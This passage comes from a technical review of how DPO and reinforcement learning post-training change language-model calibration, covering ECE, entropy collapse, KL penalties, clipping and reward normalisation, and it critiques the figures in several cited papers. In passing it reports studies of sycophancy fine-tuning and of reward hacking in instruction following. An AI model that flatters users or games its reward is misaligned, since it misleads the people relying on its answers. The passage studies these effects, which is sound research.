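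Most of this rise came after the fifth epoch, while the first-token margin barely changed and confident errors fell. The model may have become more certain of later tokens, since the confidence score averages over every token in the answer. Huang and colleagues argue that the later tokens of a name are nearly certain anyway, which would make any such effect small. Confidence could also have risen mostly among answers that stayed below 0.95, where a wrong answer does not count as a confident error. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but a histogram of confidence at epochs 5 and 10 could.

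The first-token margin does not fully predict calibration. In the standard run, the margin and ECE rose together. In the capped run, the margin grew by only 0.03 between epochs 5 and 10, but ECE rose by 0.065, more than in the standard run over the same epochs.

### Disagreements between the tables

The paper's tables conflict in ways that affect its main result. The β sweep gives standard DPO an ECE of 0.377 after one epoch at β = 0.10, while the ten-epoch table gives 0.282 after one epoch. Both tables list 1,630 confident errors for that model and 1,591 for the capped version, so they appear to describe the same checkpoints.

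The first-token margins are also inconsistent. The margin after one epoch is 3.90 in the sweep but 3.61 in the ten-epoch table, and the paper elsewhere reports 3.61 for the model before any DPO. Another table lists 3.92 after one epoch and the same final value as the ten-epoch table, 4.51. By those figures, the margin grew by about 0.6 between epochs 1 and 10, not 0.90.

If 0.377 were the right starting ECE and 0.410 the right final one, ECE would have risen by only 0.033 over nine epochs, about a quarter of the rise in the ten-epoch table. If 0.282 were the right starting ECE, the first epoch would have improved calibration from the model's pre-DPO ECE of 0.357. That would contradict the β sweep, in which every run raised ECE. Different prompts or scoring could explain a constant offset between the tables, but the paper doesn't describe such a difference.

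Two tables also differ in their counts of confident errors at the intermediate checkpoints. The percentages in the table that compares a pilot sample with the full question set correspond to about 1,683, 2,046 and 2,231 errors at epochs 2, 3 and 5, while the ten-epoch table gives 1,745, 1,890 and 2,045. In both tables, the count peaks at epoch 8 and falls by epoch 10.

Comparisons are therefore safest within one table. The row for the model before DPO in the sweep above comes from a separate table, but the ECE for DPO at β = 0.10 is nearly the same in both, at 0.378 in that table and 0.377 in the sweep. A smaller test on 2,000 questions gives some further support, with ECE rising from 0.332 to 0.360 after one epoch of DPO. The evidence for the direction of the effects is stronger than the evidence for their exact size, and the size of the ten-epoch rise is the least certain of the main figures.

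### Other starting models

The Mistral runs started from the instruction-tuned release, which was already badly calibrated, although the paper sometimes calls it an unaligned base. In the paper's comparison of published models, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.378, while the base model had 0.097. The β sweep and the ten-epoch run therefore show how further preference tuning affects an overconfident model. They don't show how quickly a well-calibrated model would lose its calibration.

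Huang and colleagues also trained the SFT version of a Tülu 3 model for one and two epochs. Between the two checkpoints, the first-token margin rose from 1.77 to 1.86, confident errors rose from 102 to 132, and accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.8%. The changes are in the same direction as for Mistral, but the counts are small and Huang and colleagues report no ECE for this comparison.

Qwen3-8B's first-token margin, by contrast, stayed near 2.20 under standard DPO, and the capped loss gave 3.4% more confident errors than the standard loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the stable margin to the model's high initial entropy of 1.65, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible first tokens. But the Tülu model's entropy was still 1.48 after an epoch of DPO, and its margin grew in the next epoch, so high entropy alone seems an incomplete explanation. The paper gives no ECE for Qwen3-8B,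 so the stable margin doesn't establish that the model's calibration was stable.

### Repeated pairs and fresh data

In ten epochs on 3,000 pairs, the model trains on each pair ten times, for a total of 30,000 comparisons. One pass over the training split of HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 dialogues, would involve more than five times as many comparisons without repeating any. The ten-epoch run therefore shows the effect of training repeatedly on a small dataset, which may differ from the effect of longer training on fresh data.

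Repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise pairs with conflicting labels and keep widening their margins, whereas fresh data would keep adding new disagreements between labels. No DPO experiment here separates the effect of repetition from that of the number of steps, which would require comparing, for example, ten epochs on 3,000 pairs with one epoch on 30,000.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers indirect evidence from fine-tuning on materials science. It trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, for one, three and five epochs on datasets with different monofact rates (the share of facts that appear only once). It measured confidence by how often the model repeated a chemical formula across 16 samples. After one epoch, ECE was about the same at every monofact rate. After three or five epochs, ECE increased with the monofact rate,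 so the extra epochs harmed calibration most at high monofact rates. The study did not present this as preference tuning, but its results support distinguishing repeated epochs from training steps on new data.

Calibration can also vary considerably from one epoch to the next. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models with SFT for ten epochs and tested them after each. It measured how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones using the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The ratio fell by as much as 0.29 between consecutive epochs, and the best way of computing confidence changed during training. The ratio can change while ECE stays the same, so this result doesn't contradict the steadier rise in the Mistral run. But it suggests that one run with six checkpoints is weak evidence about how calibration changes with each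 epoch.

### Preference pairs that reward correct answers

In *Know When You're Wrong*, a longer DPO run at a small β lowered ECE. The run started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used β = 0.05, the smallest value in Huang and colleagues' sweep. It lasted 1,600 steps of 16 pairs each, over eight times as many steps as one of their epochs. The total of 25,600 pairs was nearly as many comparisons as in the ten-epoch Mistral run. Because the dataset had 35,000 examples, the run did not complete a full pass through it.

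The main difference was in the labels. The preferred response was the correct answer, and the rejected one was a randomly chosen wrong option or, for maths and trivia questions, an empty response. The model also trained on examples that asked whether a given answer was right. Preferences in this dataset therefore depended on which answer was correct, and the questions were of the same kinds as those in the test.

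Across seven tasks, ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.117 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.3%. The paper reports accuracy and confidence for ten equal-sized groups of answers per task, which makes it possible to calculate average confidence directly:

| Task | Average confidence, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four classification tasks | 98.5% → 99.4% | 82.0% → 87.5% | 0.165 → 0.120 |
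| Grade-school maths | 99.3% → 98.5% | 92.5% → 93.8% | 0.069 → 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | 72.1% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 53.3% | 0.255 → 0.172 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 82.1% → 73.0% | 72.7% → 72.0% | 0.158 → 0.123 |

On the classification tasks, DPO raised the model's confidence slightly and its accuracy much more. The rise in confidence added 0.9 points to ECE, while the rise in accuracy removed 5.5. The model's confidence was still close to 1 on nearly all its answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the second-least confident tenth of its answers had an average confidence of 1.000 and an accuracy of 62%.

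On the maths and trivia tasks, confidence is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether its own answer is right. The formula for splitting ECE does not hold here. After DPO, average confidence on TriviaQA was 52.9% and accuracy was almost equal at 53.3%, yet ECE was 0.172 because the model was underconfident in the five least confident groups and overconfident in the other five. In the lowest group, confidence was almost zero, though 14% of the answers were right.

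The paper also finds that average AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785, and concludes that DPO weakened the link between confidence and correctness. Nearly all of this fall came from the maths task, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average across the other six tasks barely changed. Part of the drop on maths could come from the scoring, which sets the probability of "Yes" or "No" to zero if it is not among the model's 20 most likely tokens. If "No" falls outside the top 20 on many questions, the model's confidence is exactly 1 on all of them, so the scores can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones within that group.

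SFT on the correct answers from the same data, also for 1,600 steps, gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.034 and an accuracy of 82.0%. Labels that track correctness can therefore keep DPO from raising ECE, but they did not make the DPO model well calibrated. The experiment used only one β and has results only for the final model, so it doesn't show whether a larger β or a shorter run would have improved calibration.

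*TUR-DPO* (2026) also reports a lower average ECE after standard DPO (0.101) than after SFT (0.112). Its confidence figures came from a separate verifier and a judge, so they are weak evidence about the model's own answer probabilities.

Higher accuracy can also come with poorer recognition of the remaining errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The paper suggests that preference training made the model more confident in its answers. DPO may instead have fixed the errors that were easiest to spot, which would lower the share flagged even if the model could check any given answer as well as before. Testing the model from before and after DPO on the same set of wrong answers would distinguish the two explanations.

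## Reinforcement learning runs: KL penalty, entropy and number of steps

No published sweep of the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning appears to report ECE, and many recent runs have no KL penalty at all. Reinforcement learning should still be the best setting for studying how a KL budget affects calibration, because a developer can measure drift at every step on the responses the model is writing. DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, while in reinforcement learning the model writes new responses throughout training and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Most of the evidence concerns training length and entropy. It suggests that reinforcement learning usually raises a model's confidence, but that ECE can rise or fall, depending on how much accuracy improves.

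### How a run spends its KL budget

RLHF has traditionally used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the model in small steps and usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. The penalty for each token is β times the log ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. A token whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.47β, and the penalties are summed over the response.

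The simplest approach is to fix β and accept whatever drift results. A controller instead holds drift near a target, for example by doubling β when drift exceeds 1.5 times the target and halving it when drift falls below two thirds of the target. *expo* (2026) traces this idea to PPO and proposes a controller that raises the penalty on batches where the model mostly succeeds and lowers it on batches where the model mostly fails. This may help the model learn, but it allows the most drift on questions where extra confidence would do the most harm.

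A developer can also set β to a small value or zero and stop the run when drift reaches a limit. For a single question with two possible answers, both methods give the same probabilities at the same drift. If answer A starts at 0.60 and gains probability, a drift of 0.26 nats always puts it at 0.92. Over many questions, the methods can distribute the same average drift differently. At the optimum, a fixed penalty results in more drift where reward differences are larger, while early stopping results in more drift on whatever the model learns fastest.

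Small updates can still add up to a large drift from the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found, in experiments with Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, that PPO kept successive versions of the model close together even in runs that eventually over-optimised the reward. With a well-tuned KL coefficient, drift from the reference model grew quickly at first and then slowly. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for high entropy did not control drift reliably.

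Most RLVR runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. The KL penalty, if there is one, goes directly into the loss.

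Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, give the KL penalty's effect on a sampled token as $-\beta(1-u)$, where $u$ is the token's reference probability divided by its current one. The downward pull on a token that has gained probability is at most β, while the upward pull on one that has lost probability has no limit. They conclude that the penalty mainly limits how far probabilities fall.

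That conclusion leaves out how often the model samples each token. Suppose A rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and B falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The pull is 0.37β each time the model samples A and 7β each time it samples B, but it samples A nineteen times as often, so the penalty restrains A as much as it supports B, by an average of 0.35β. Averaged over samples, the penalty acts like the forward KL penalty, which slows collapse more than the usual penalty does at the same β. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a related warning that differentiating a log ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence.

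### Reward and the square root of drift

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is an early study of drift during RLHF from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with PPO and plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The relation was roughly linear for much of training.

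They use a series expansion to explain why reward grows with $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. KL divergence is at its minimum when the trained model is identical to the initial one, so a small change in the model increases it in proportion to the square of the change. Reward has no such minimum there, because nobody had optimised the initial model for reward, so it increases in proportion to the change itself.

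The same argument applies to confidence. If an answer starts at probability $p$ and gains a small amount $\varepsilon$, then on a two-answer question

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.60$, the gain in confidence is about $0.69\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. Cutting the KL budget to a quarter would only halve the gain, and the first tenth of the budget would bring almost a third of it. If accuracy stays the same, the calibration gap should grow in the same way. Bai and colleagues plotted reward but not calibration, so this prediction remains untested.

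They also conjecture that in the straight-line region, training may focus the model on a subset of its existing behaviours instead of teaching it new skills. This resembles sharpening, although a whole response can become more probable without changing the model's confidence about facts.

### Training with little or no penalty

Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 in their runs. The KL divergence was typically below 100 nats per response, so the penalty lowered the reward by at most about 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had little effect during most of training and might be completely unnecessary.

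The closed-form optimum at such a small β is so sharp that a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds between two responses by about 22,000. The penalty therefore cannot explain why these models stayed close to their starting point, and the number and size of the updates must have mattered more.

Many recent RLVR runs drop the KL penalty. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* because doing so "became a common practice". The widely used GRPO variant DAPO has no KL term, and the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose also removes it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing the penalty can improve performance. Without the penalty, developers don't need to keep the reference model in memory, so they also lose the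 routine measurement of drift from that model.

### PPO runs with and without a loss of calibration

Zhu and colleagues found no significant loss of calibration after three epochs of PPO on a model already tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In an earlier experiment, they tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions for three epochs. ECE worsened visibly over the epochs when they updated all the weights, but often changed by only about 0.001 when they used LoRA.

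One possible reason is that instruction tuning had already harmed the model's calibration, leaving less room for further damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues started DPO from a Mistral model with an ECE of 0.357, and the ECE still rose.

LoRA is a more likely reason. It had nearly stopped the loss during instruction tuning, so it could have done the same during PPO. The PPO learning rate was also about 21 times lower than the rate for instruction tuning with LoRA. The experiment had no PPO run that updated all the weights, so it cannot separate the effect of PPO from the effect of LoRA.

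The paper gives neither a KL coefficient nor a measurement of drift from the starting model, so the result could mean either that PPO preserves calibration as a model drifts or that this model hardly drifted. Its claim that RLHF helps in "maintaining calibration accuracy" is stronger than the experiment supports.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a similar result with GRPO, even though the reward was designed to cause harm. The reward gave Qwen3-8B one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, and up to half a point more for confident language. After 750 steps at β = 0.1, ECE on 1,000 exam questions went from 0.097 to 0.103. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the trained model ran from 0.082 to 0.135, so the test could have missed an increase as large as those in the DPO experiments.

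Sahoo's training loss gives a rough estimate of drift. If each batch was used for only one update, the reward part of the GRPO loss averages to about zero, and the rest is β times the drift. The final loss of 0.016 would then mean a drift of about 0.16 nats per token, which is substantial over a whole response. This suggests that the model changed how it responded to planted answers without changing its option-letter probabilities much.

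Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that PPO worsened calibration. They trained supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts and asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 10. PPO generally improved accuracy, but it raised ECE and made the models worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

To find the cause, they added a confidence score of 0–3 to one copy of each response and 7–10 to another, then compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the response. Retraining the reward model to give higher rewards for low confidence on rejected responses reduced ECE. This is strong evidence that rewards can cause overconfidence in stated scores, but it does not contradict the null result of Zhu and colleagues,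 who measured token probabilities.

### Entropy collapse and miscalibration

For the two-answer question, entropy is 0.67 nats when A has a probability of 0.60 and 0.28 nats when A has a probability of 0.92, whether or not A is right. RLVR papers usually average entropy over tokens, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* distinguishes this from the entropy of whole responses and of final answers. For example, a model could write almost the same way every time and still split its answers between A and B.

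Entropy often falls steeply during reinforcement learning, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token fell steadily. Training on high-reward examples produced much lower entropy than training on low-reward ones, so training did not simply sharpen the output distribution uniformly.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the link between entropy and calibration by changing entropy directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems and added an entropy term to the objective, with a coefficient of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A negative coefficient encourages entropy collapse and a positive one opposes it. Collapse was most severe at −0.001 and least severe at 0.002, and miscalibration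 followed the same order.

This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, because the researchers changed the entropy coefficient themselves. But they tracked only entropy at each step. They compared calibration before and after training by plotting the average log-probability per token for right and wrong responses, not by computing ECE. After ordinary GRPO, right and wrong responses were both more probable, and the difference between them was smaller. The model's probabilities had therefore become less useful for telling right responses from wrong ones, but the plots don't show how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

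Entropy alone cannot determine ECE, because ECE also depends on accuracy. Across training, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy coefficient to keep entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on a maths competition still improved, and ended higher than without the adjustment.

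The starting checkpoint also affects how far entropy falls. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, ran 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty on versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model. Entropy fell by 37% in the version with one epoch of SFT and by 78% in the version with 5.8 epochs, whose entropy was already much lower at the start. Adding a KL penalty did not rescue the second version. If the reference was that low-entropy checkpoint, the penalty could only have pulled the model back towards a distribution that was already narrow. Aphale and Liu did not measure calibration.

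### Clipping and rising probabilities

PPO and GRPO sample a batch of responses and often make several updates from it. To keep the model from moving too far on old samples, they compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds $1 + \epsilon$, and one with a negative advantage stops once it falls below $1 - \epsilon$. ε is usually 0.2.

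Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and found that by step 240, its confidence had moved close to 1 for both right and wrong solutions. They attribute this to an asymmetry in clipping, which they say preserves upward pushes and cuts off downward ones. However, the clipping rule as they write it stops both at a threshold.

Clipping limits how much probability unlikely tokens can gain, but it doesn't limit highly likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops at 1.2 times that value, or 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1.

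Experiments by Jin and colleagues support this explanation. Raising only the upper limit to 1.28 made entropy rise instead of collapse, even though it allowed larger increases in probability. Letting probabilities fall further, to 0.72 of their sampled value, made the collapse worse. Entropy was higher without clipping than with the default limits.

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch between one, two and four. More updates made entropy fall faster with the default limits and rise faster with the raised upper limit, so longer training has no fixed effect on entropy. If calibration follows entropy, the number of steps alone will not predict calibration either, though they did not measure calibration in these runs.

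### The effect of normalising rewards

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cause overconfidence by itself. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the log-likelihood they gave the actual outcome, which should teach them the true probability. On synthetic data, ECE was 0.239 with ordinary GRPO, 0.002 with GRPO without the division, and 0.005 with PPO. On data from biological experiments, ECE was 0.292, 0.036 and 0.038 respectively, and accuracy was almost the same for all three.

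A short calculation shows why. Suppose an event has a probability $p$ and the model's sampled predictions are close to $q$. A slightly higher prediction gains reward at a rate of $1/q$ if the event happens and loses it at a rate of $1/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The average push is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero at $q = p$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both rates equal in size, so the push becomes proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half, and training keeps raising $q$ towards 1.

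Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by a standard deviation $s$ has the same effect as multiplying β by $s$, except that it also changes the step size. With right-or-wrong rewards, $s$ is 0.5 if half the answers in the group are right and 0.14 if 98% are, so the penalty weakens as the model's answers converge.

When A is right on 60% of questions and the model can't tell which ones, GRPO's reward and penalty balance at a probability of 0.97 for A, with β = 0.1 and large groups. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, they balance at 0.85. The closed-form optimum under the usual KL penalty is 0.92, so a β of 0.1 in GRPO is not equivalent to the same value in the standard objective.

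### Why correctness rewards don't teach calibrated confidence

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that an RLVR reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so nothing in the objective lowers the model's confidence in an error. GRPO can make a wrong answer less likely only if the same group contains a right one. When every response is wrong, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. If the model gives a wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight will contain only the wrong answer and so do nothing to correct it.

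In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on a maths competition. Average confidence rose steadily during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

They argue that this kind of training inevitably causes overconfidence. Their first proposition states that, without an entropy term, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof shows only that one such optimum exists, and a model that divides its probability between two correct responses also gets the full reward. Moreover, a model that is certain and always right is not overconfident. It becomes overconfident if it stays just as certain on new questions but is no longer right.

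A second proposition states that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model. If confident responses are more often right, reinforcing right responses also raises average confidence. But the proof holds accuracy fixed in the calibration loss, although the same update raises it. In that idealised update, accuracy rises in proportion to the variance of the reward, and confidence in proportion to the covariance between confidence and reward. For a question the model gets right half the time, the variance of the reward is 0.25. Ma and colleagues report a variance in confidence of 0.006 before training, so the covariance can be at most about 0.04. Accuracy should therefore rise faster than confidence on the training questions, and the gap between them should narrow.

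Results that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces from an earlier study fit this account. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO without a KL penalty on questions about Wikipedia passages, some of them with relevant paragraphs missing. The last column estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE:

| Test questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
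| Same kind as training | Before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| | After | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Six other datasets | Before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| | After | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

Confidence seems to have reached its maximum on both sets of questions. ECE fell on the questions like the training data, where accuracy rose by 23 points, so a developer who checked only those would have seen an improvement. It increased on the other set, where accuracy hardly changed. After training, the AUROC was 0.50 on both sets, so the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

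Yaldiz and colleagues found much the same in the probability of the final answer token. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, again without a KL penalty:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Estimated average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5% → 73.7% | 0.299 → 0.244 | 97.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% → 81.8% | 0.210 → 0.170 | 97.9% → 98.8% |
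| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% → 83.8% | 0.168 → 0.148 | 97.3% → 98.6% |

ECE fell in all three models because accuracy rose more than confidence. SFT on the same questions lowered ECE much further, to between 0.06 and 0.09, but raised accuracy less.

To find out why GRPO left confidence so high, researchers sampled 64 responses per question from each starting model. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing responses more likely relative to others, and there were hardly any with lower confidence in the final token for GRPO to reinforce.

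They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning taken from another question, which led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, with its confidence still close to 1. The final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether that reasoning is correct. The share of sampled responses that reach each answer could be a better measure. A model that reaches A in 60% of its samples may be well calibrated on that measure, even if it writes "A" with near certainty each time it reaches that answer.

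Reinforcement learning can improve calibration when the reward depends on it. In the study reproduced in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, the researchers also trained the model with a reward for accurate stated confidence. Its ECE was then 0.03 on questions like the training data and 0.21 on the other datasets, and its accuracy was close to or above that of the ordinary run. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) added a calibration reward and reduced ECE from about 0.30 to 0.13 within 4,000 training examples, while ordinary RLVR remained far worse calibrated.

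### Sweeps of the KL coefficient

The available sweeps measure reward, response quality or task success. *SuperHF* (2023) varied the KL coefficient in RLHF from 0 to 0.4. Reward was lowest without a penalty (−2.86) and highest at a coefficient of 0.2 (−1.85). The closed-form optimum predicts higher reward without the penalty, but this did not happen because training was unstable at low coefficients.

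A KL penalty strong enough to preserve a model's other qualities can also prevent learning. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a coefficient of 0.05 kept response quality at its original level, but the instruction-following score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. A similar run might preserve calibration because the model barely learned, so it would show little about whether a model can learn while staying calibrated.

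*ARMOR* (2026) tested several coefficients after resetting the reference to the best checkpoint so far, and found that the usual KL penalty was not enough to make training both stable and productive. The penalty is small even when the model stops giving other good responses. In the two-answer question, moving all the probability to A lowers the reward by only about 0.03 points at β = 0.05.

The closest available evidence on overconfidence comes from visual navigation. In *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model moves through a simulated building to find the view that matches a target image and chooses when to stop. In one version of the model, the share of stops at the wrong place or angle rose from 7.9% before GRPO on single steps to 20.6% afterwards. Li and colleagues also trained a second version at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05, and its success rate fell by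 9.8 to 15.4 percentage points.

Stopping too early resembles a confident error, but the experiment did not compare the model's probability of stopping with how often stopping was right. The first version's success rate also fell from 44.2% to 26.2%, so more of its stops could have been wrong because it navigated worse, with no change in its confidence. Results from two values of β on one navigation task are also weak evidence about calibration on factual questions. A direct test would train the same model at several KL coefficients and record ECE, accuracy and drift on the same test questions at each checkpoint.

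## Whether calibration decays gradually or abruptly

No published preference-tuning run appears to show calibration breaking down suddenly, but few runs have enough checkpoints to rule it out. Calibration changes a lot between checkpoints from different stages of post-training, but the available curves within a single stage are mostly smooth. Hardly anyone has measured calibration over the first steps of a run, where a sudden change would be easiest to miss.

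### Entropy and confident errors in Tülu 3

Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B at the end of each training stage on their 22,267 factual questions. They measured first-token entropy and counted the right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95:

| Checkpoint | First-token entropy (nats) | First-token margin | Confident right answers | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 1.26 | 6.49% | 0.28% |
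| SFT | 2.82 | 1.47 | 13.25% | 1.16% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.78 | 21.29% | 2.79% |
| RLVR | 1.94 | 2.02 | 24.62% | 3.83% |

Entropy fell by 0.81 nats in SFT, 0.67 in DPO and 0.21 in RLVR. The total drop of 1.69 nats is about the same as going from an even choice among 38 tokens to an even choice among 7. Confident errors rose most in DPO, by 1.63 percentage points, compared with 0.88 in SFT and 1.04 in RLVR. The largest relative increase was in SFT, which quadrupled confident errors, while DPO multiplied them by 2.4.

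The series doesn't include ECE, but the last two columns show how well calibrated the most confident answers were. When a calibrated model's confidence is above 0.95, it is wrong at most 5% of the time. The base model was wrong 4.1% of the time, and this rose to 8.0% after SFT, 11.6% after DPO and 13.5% after RLVR. SFT and DPO raised the error rate by similar amounts, and RLVR raised it by about half as much. These answers account for only a small part of ECE, though. Even if the RLVR model were completely certain of all of them, they would add no more than 0.038 to it.

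Checkpoints from within the DPO stage would show whether the change there was gradual. Huang and colleagues also ran DPO on the Tülu 3 SFT model themselves, but the results don't fit the series. After one epoch, their model had an entropy of 1.48 nats, well below the official DPO checkpoint's. Yet it made only 102 confident errors, compared with 258 for the SFT model it started from. The two evaluations probably used different prompts or scoring. The base model's count also differs between tables, at 63 in this series and 38 in the paper's main comparison.

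### Answer length in the Zephyr series

Huang and colleagues also tested three stages of Zephyr, which starts from the base Mistral-7B:

| Checkpoint | First-token entropy (nats) | First-token margin | Length of right / wrong answers (tokens) | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.15 | 1.59 | 3.0 / 3.2 | 186 |
| SFT | 1.98 | 1.47 | 9.6 / 12.5 | 13 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 3.85 | 29.3 / 40.9 | 655 |

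Confident errors nearly vanished in SFT and then rose fifty-fold in DPO. This apparently abrupt change may partly reflect longer answers, because the confidence score averages over every token. The base model usually gave only a name, while the later models wrote sentences.

Extra words can lower the score. A three-token name with a probability of 0.99 per token scores 0.99. Adding eight ordinary words with a probability of 0.8 each lowers the score to 0.85, even though the name's probability hasn't changed. Huang and colleagues explain the low count of confident errors after SFT this way, and they support the explanation by lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80. At 0.80, the SFT model makes more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341), whereas at 0.95 it makes fewer.

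Extra words can also raise the score. If a model gives the first token of a three-token name a probability of 0.6 and the other two a probability of 1, the name scores 0.84. If the same 0.6 token appears in a 30-token answer whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the answer scores 0.97. Some of Zephyr's 655 confident errors could therefore be long answers in which the name had a much lower probability than the score.

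First-token entropy and margin don't depend on answer length, but they may not measure certainty about the fact. An answer often begins with a word such as "The", which the model can predict without knowing the fact. The two measures also conflict for Zephyr's SFT stage, where entropy fell by 37% but the margin shrank slightly. Tülu 3's series is better evidence because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

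### Why any change between stages looks like a step

Xiao and colleagues plotted ECE on exam questions for the pre-trained, SFT and DPO models in the Tülu 3 lineage. They give a number only for the DPO model, an ECE of 0.195. However, their link for that model leads to the final Tülu 3 release, which Huang and colleagues list as the RLVR checkpoint. The change after SFT may therefore combine the effects of DPO and RLVR.

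*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four model families before and after full post-training and found that the models were consistently overconfident afterwards. Measurements at only two points can't distinguish a gradual change from an abrupt one. Testing after every stage narrows down when the change happened, but with only one measurement per stage, a gradual change within a stage still looks like a step.

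*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) followed OLMo-3 and SmolLM3 through many pre-training checkpoints and then through their post-training stages, testing alternative computations inside each model. It found a plateau during pre-training and a clear change at the first post-training stage, and concluded that post-training "saturates confidence". This suggests that the sharpening began in post-training. But the study doesn't show whether the change was sudden within SFT, and it didn't measure ECE.

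Stages also differ in their data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT and 4% in DPO, while Instruct lost 38% and 23%. The same sequence of methods can thus distribute the loss differently across stages. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, so over Instruct's full training, diversity fell by 62%, partly recovered, and then fell again in DPO.

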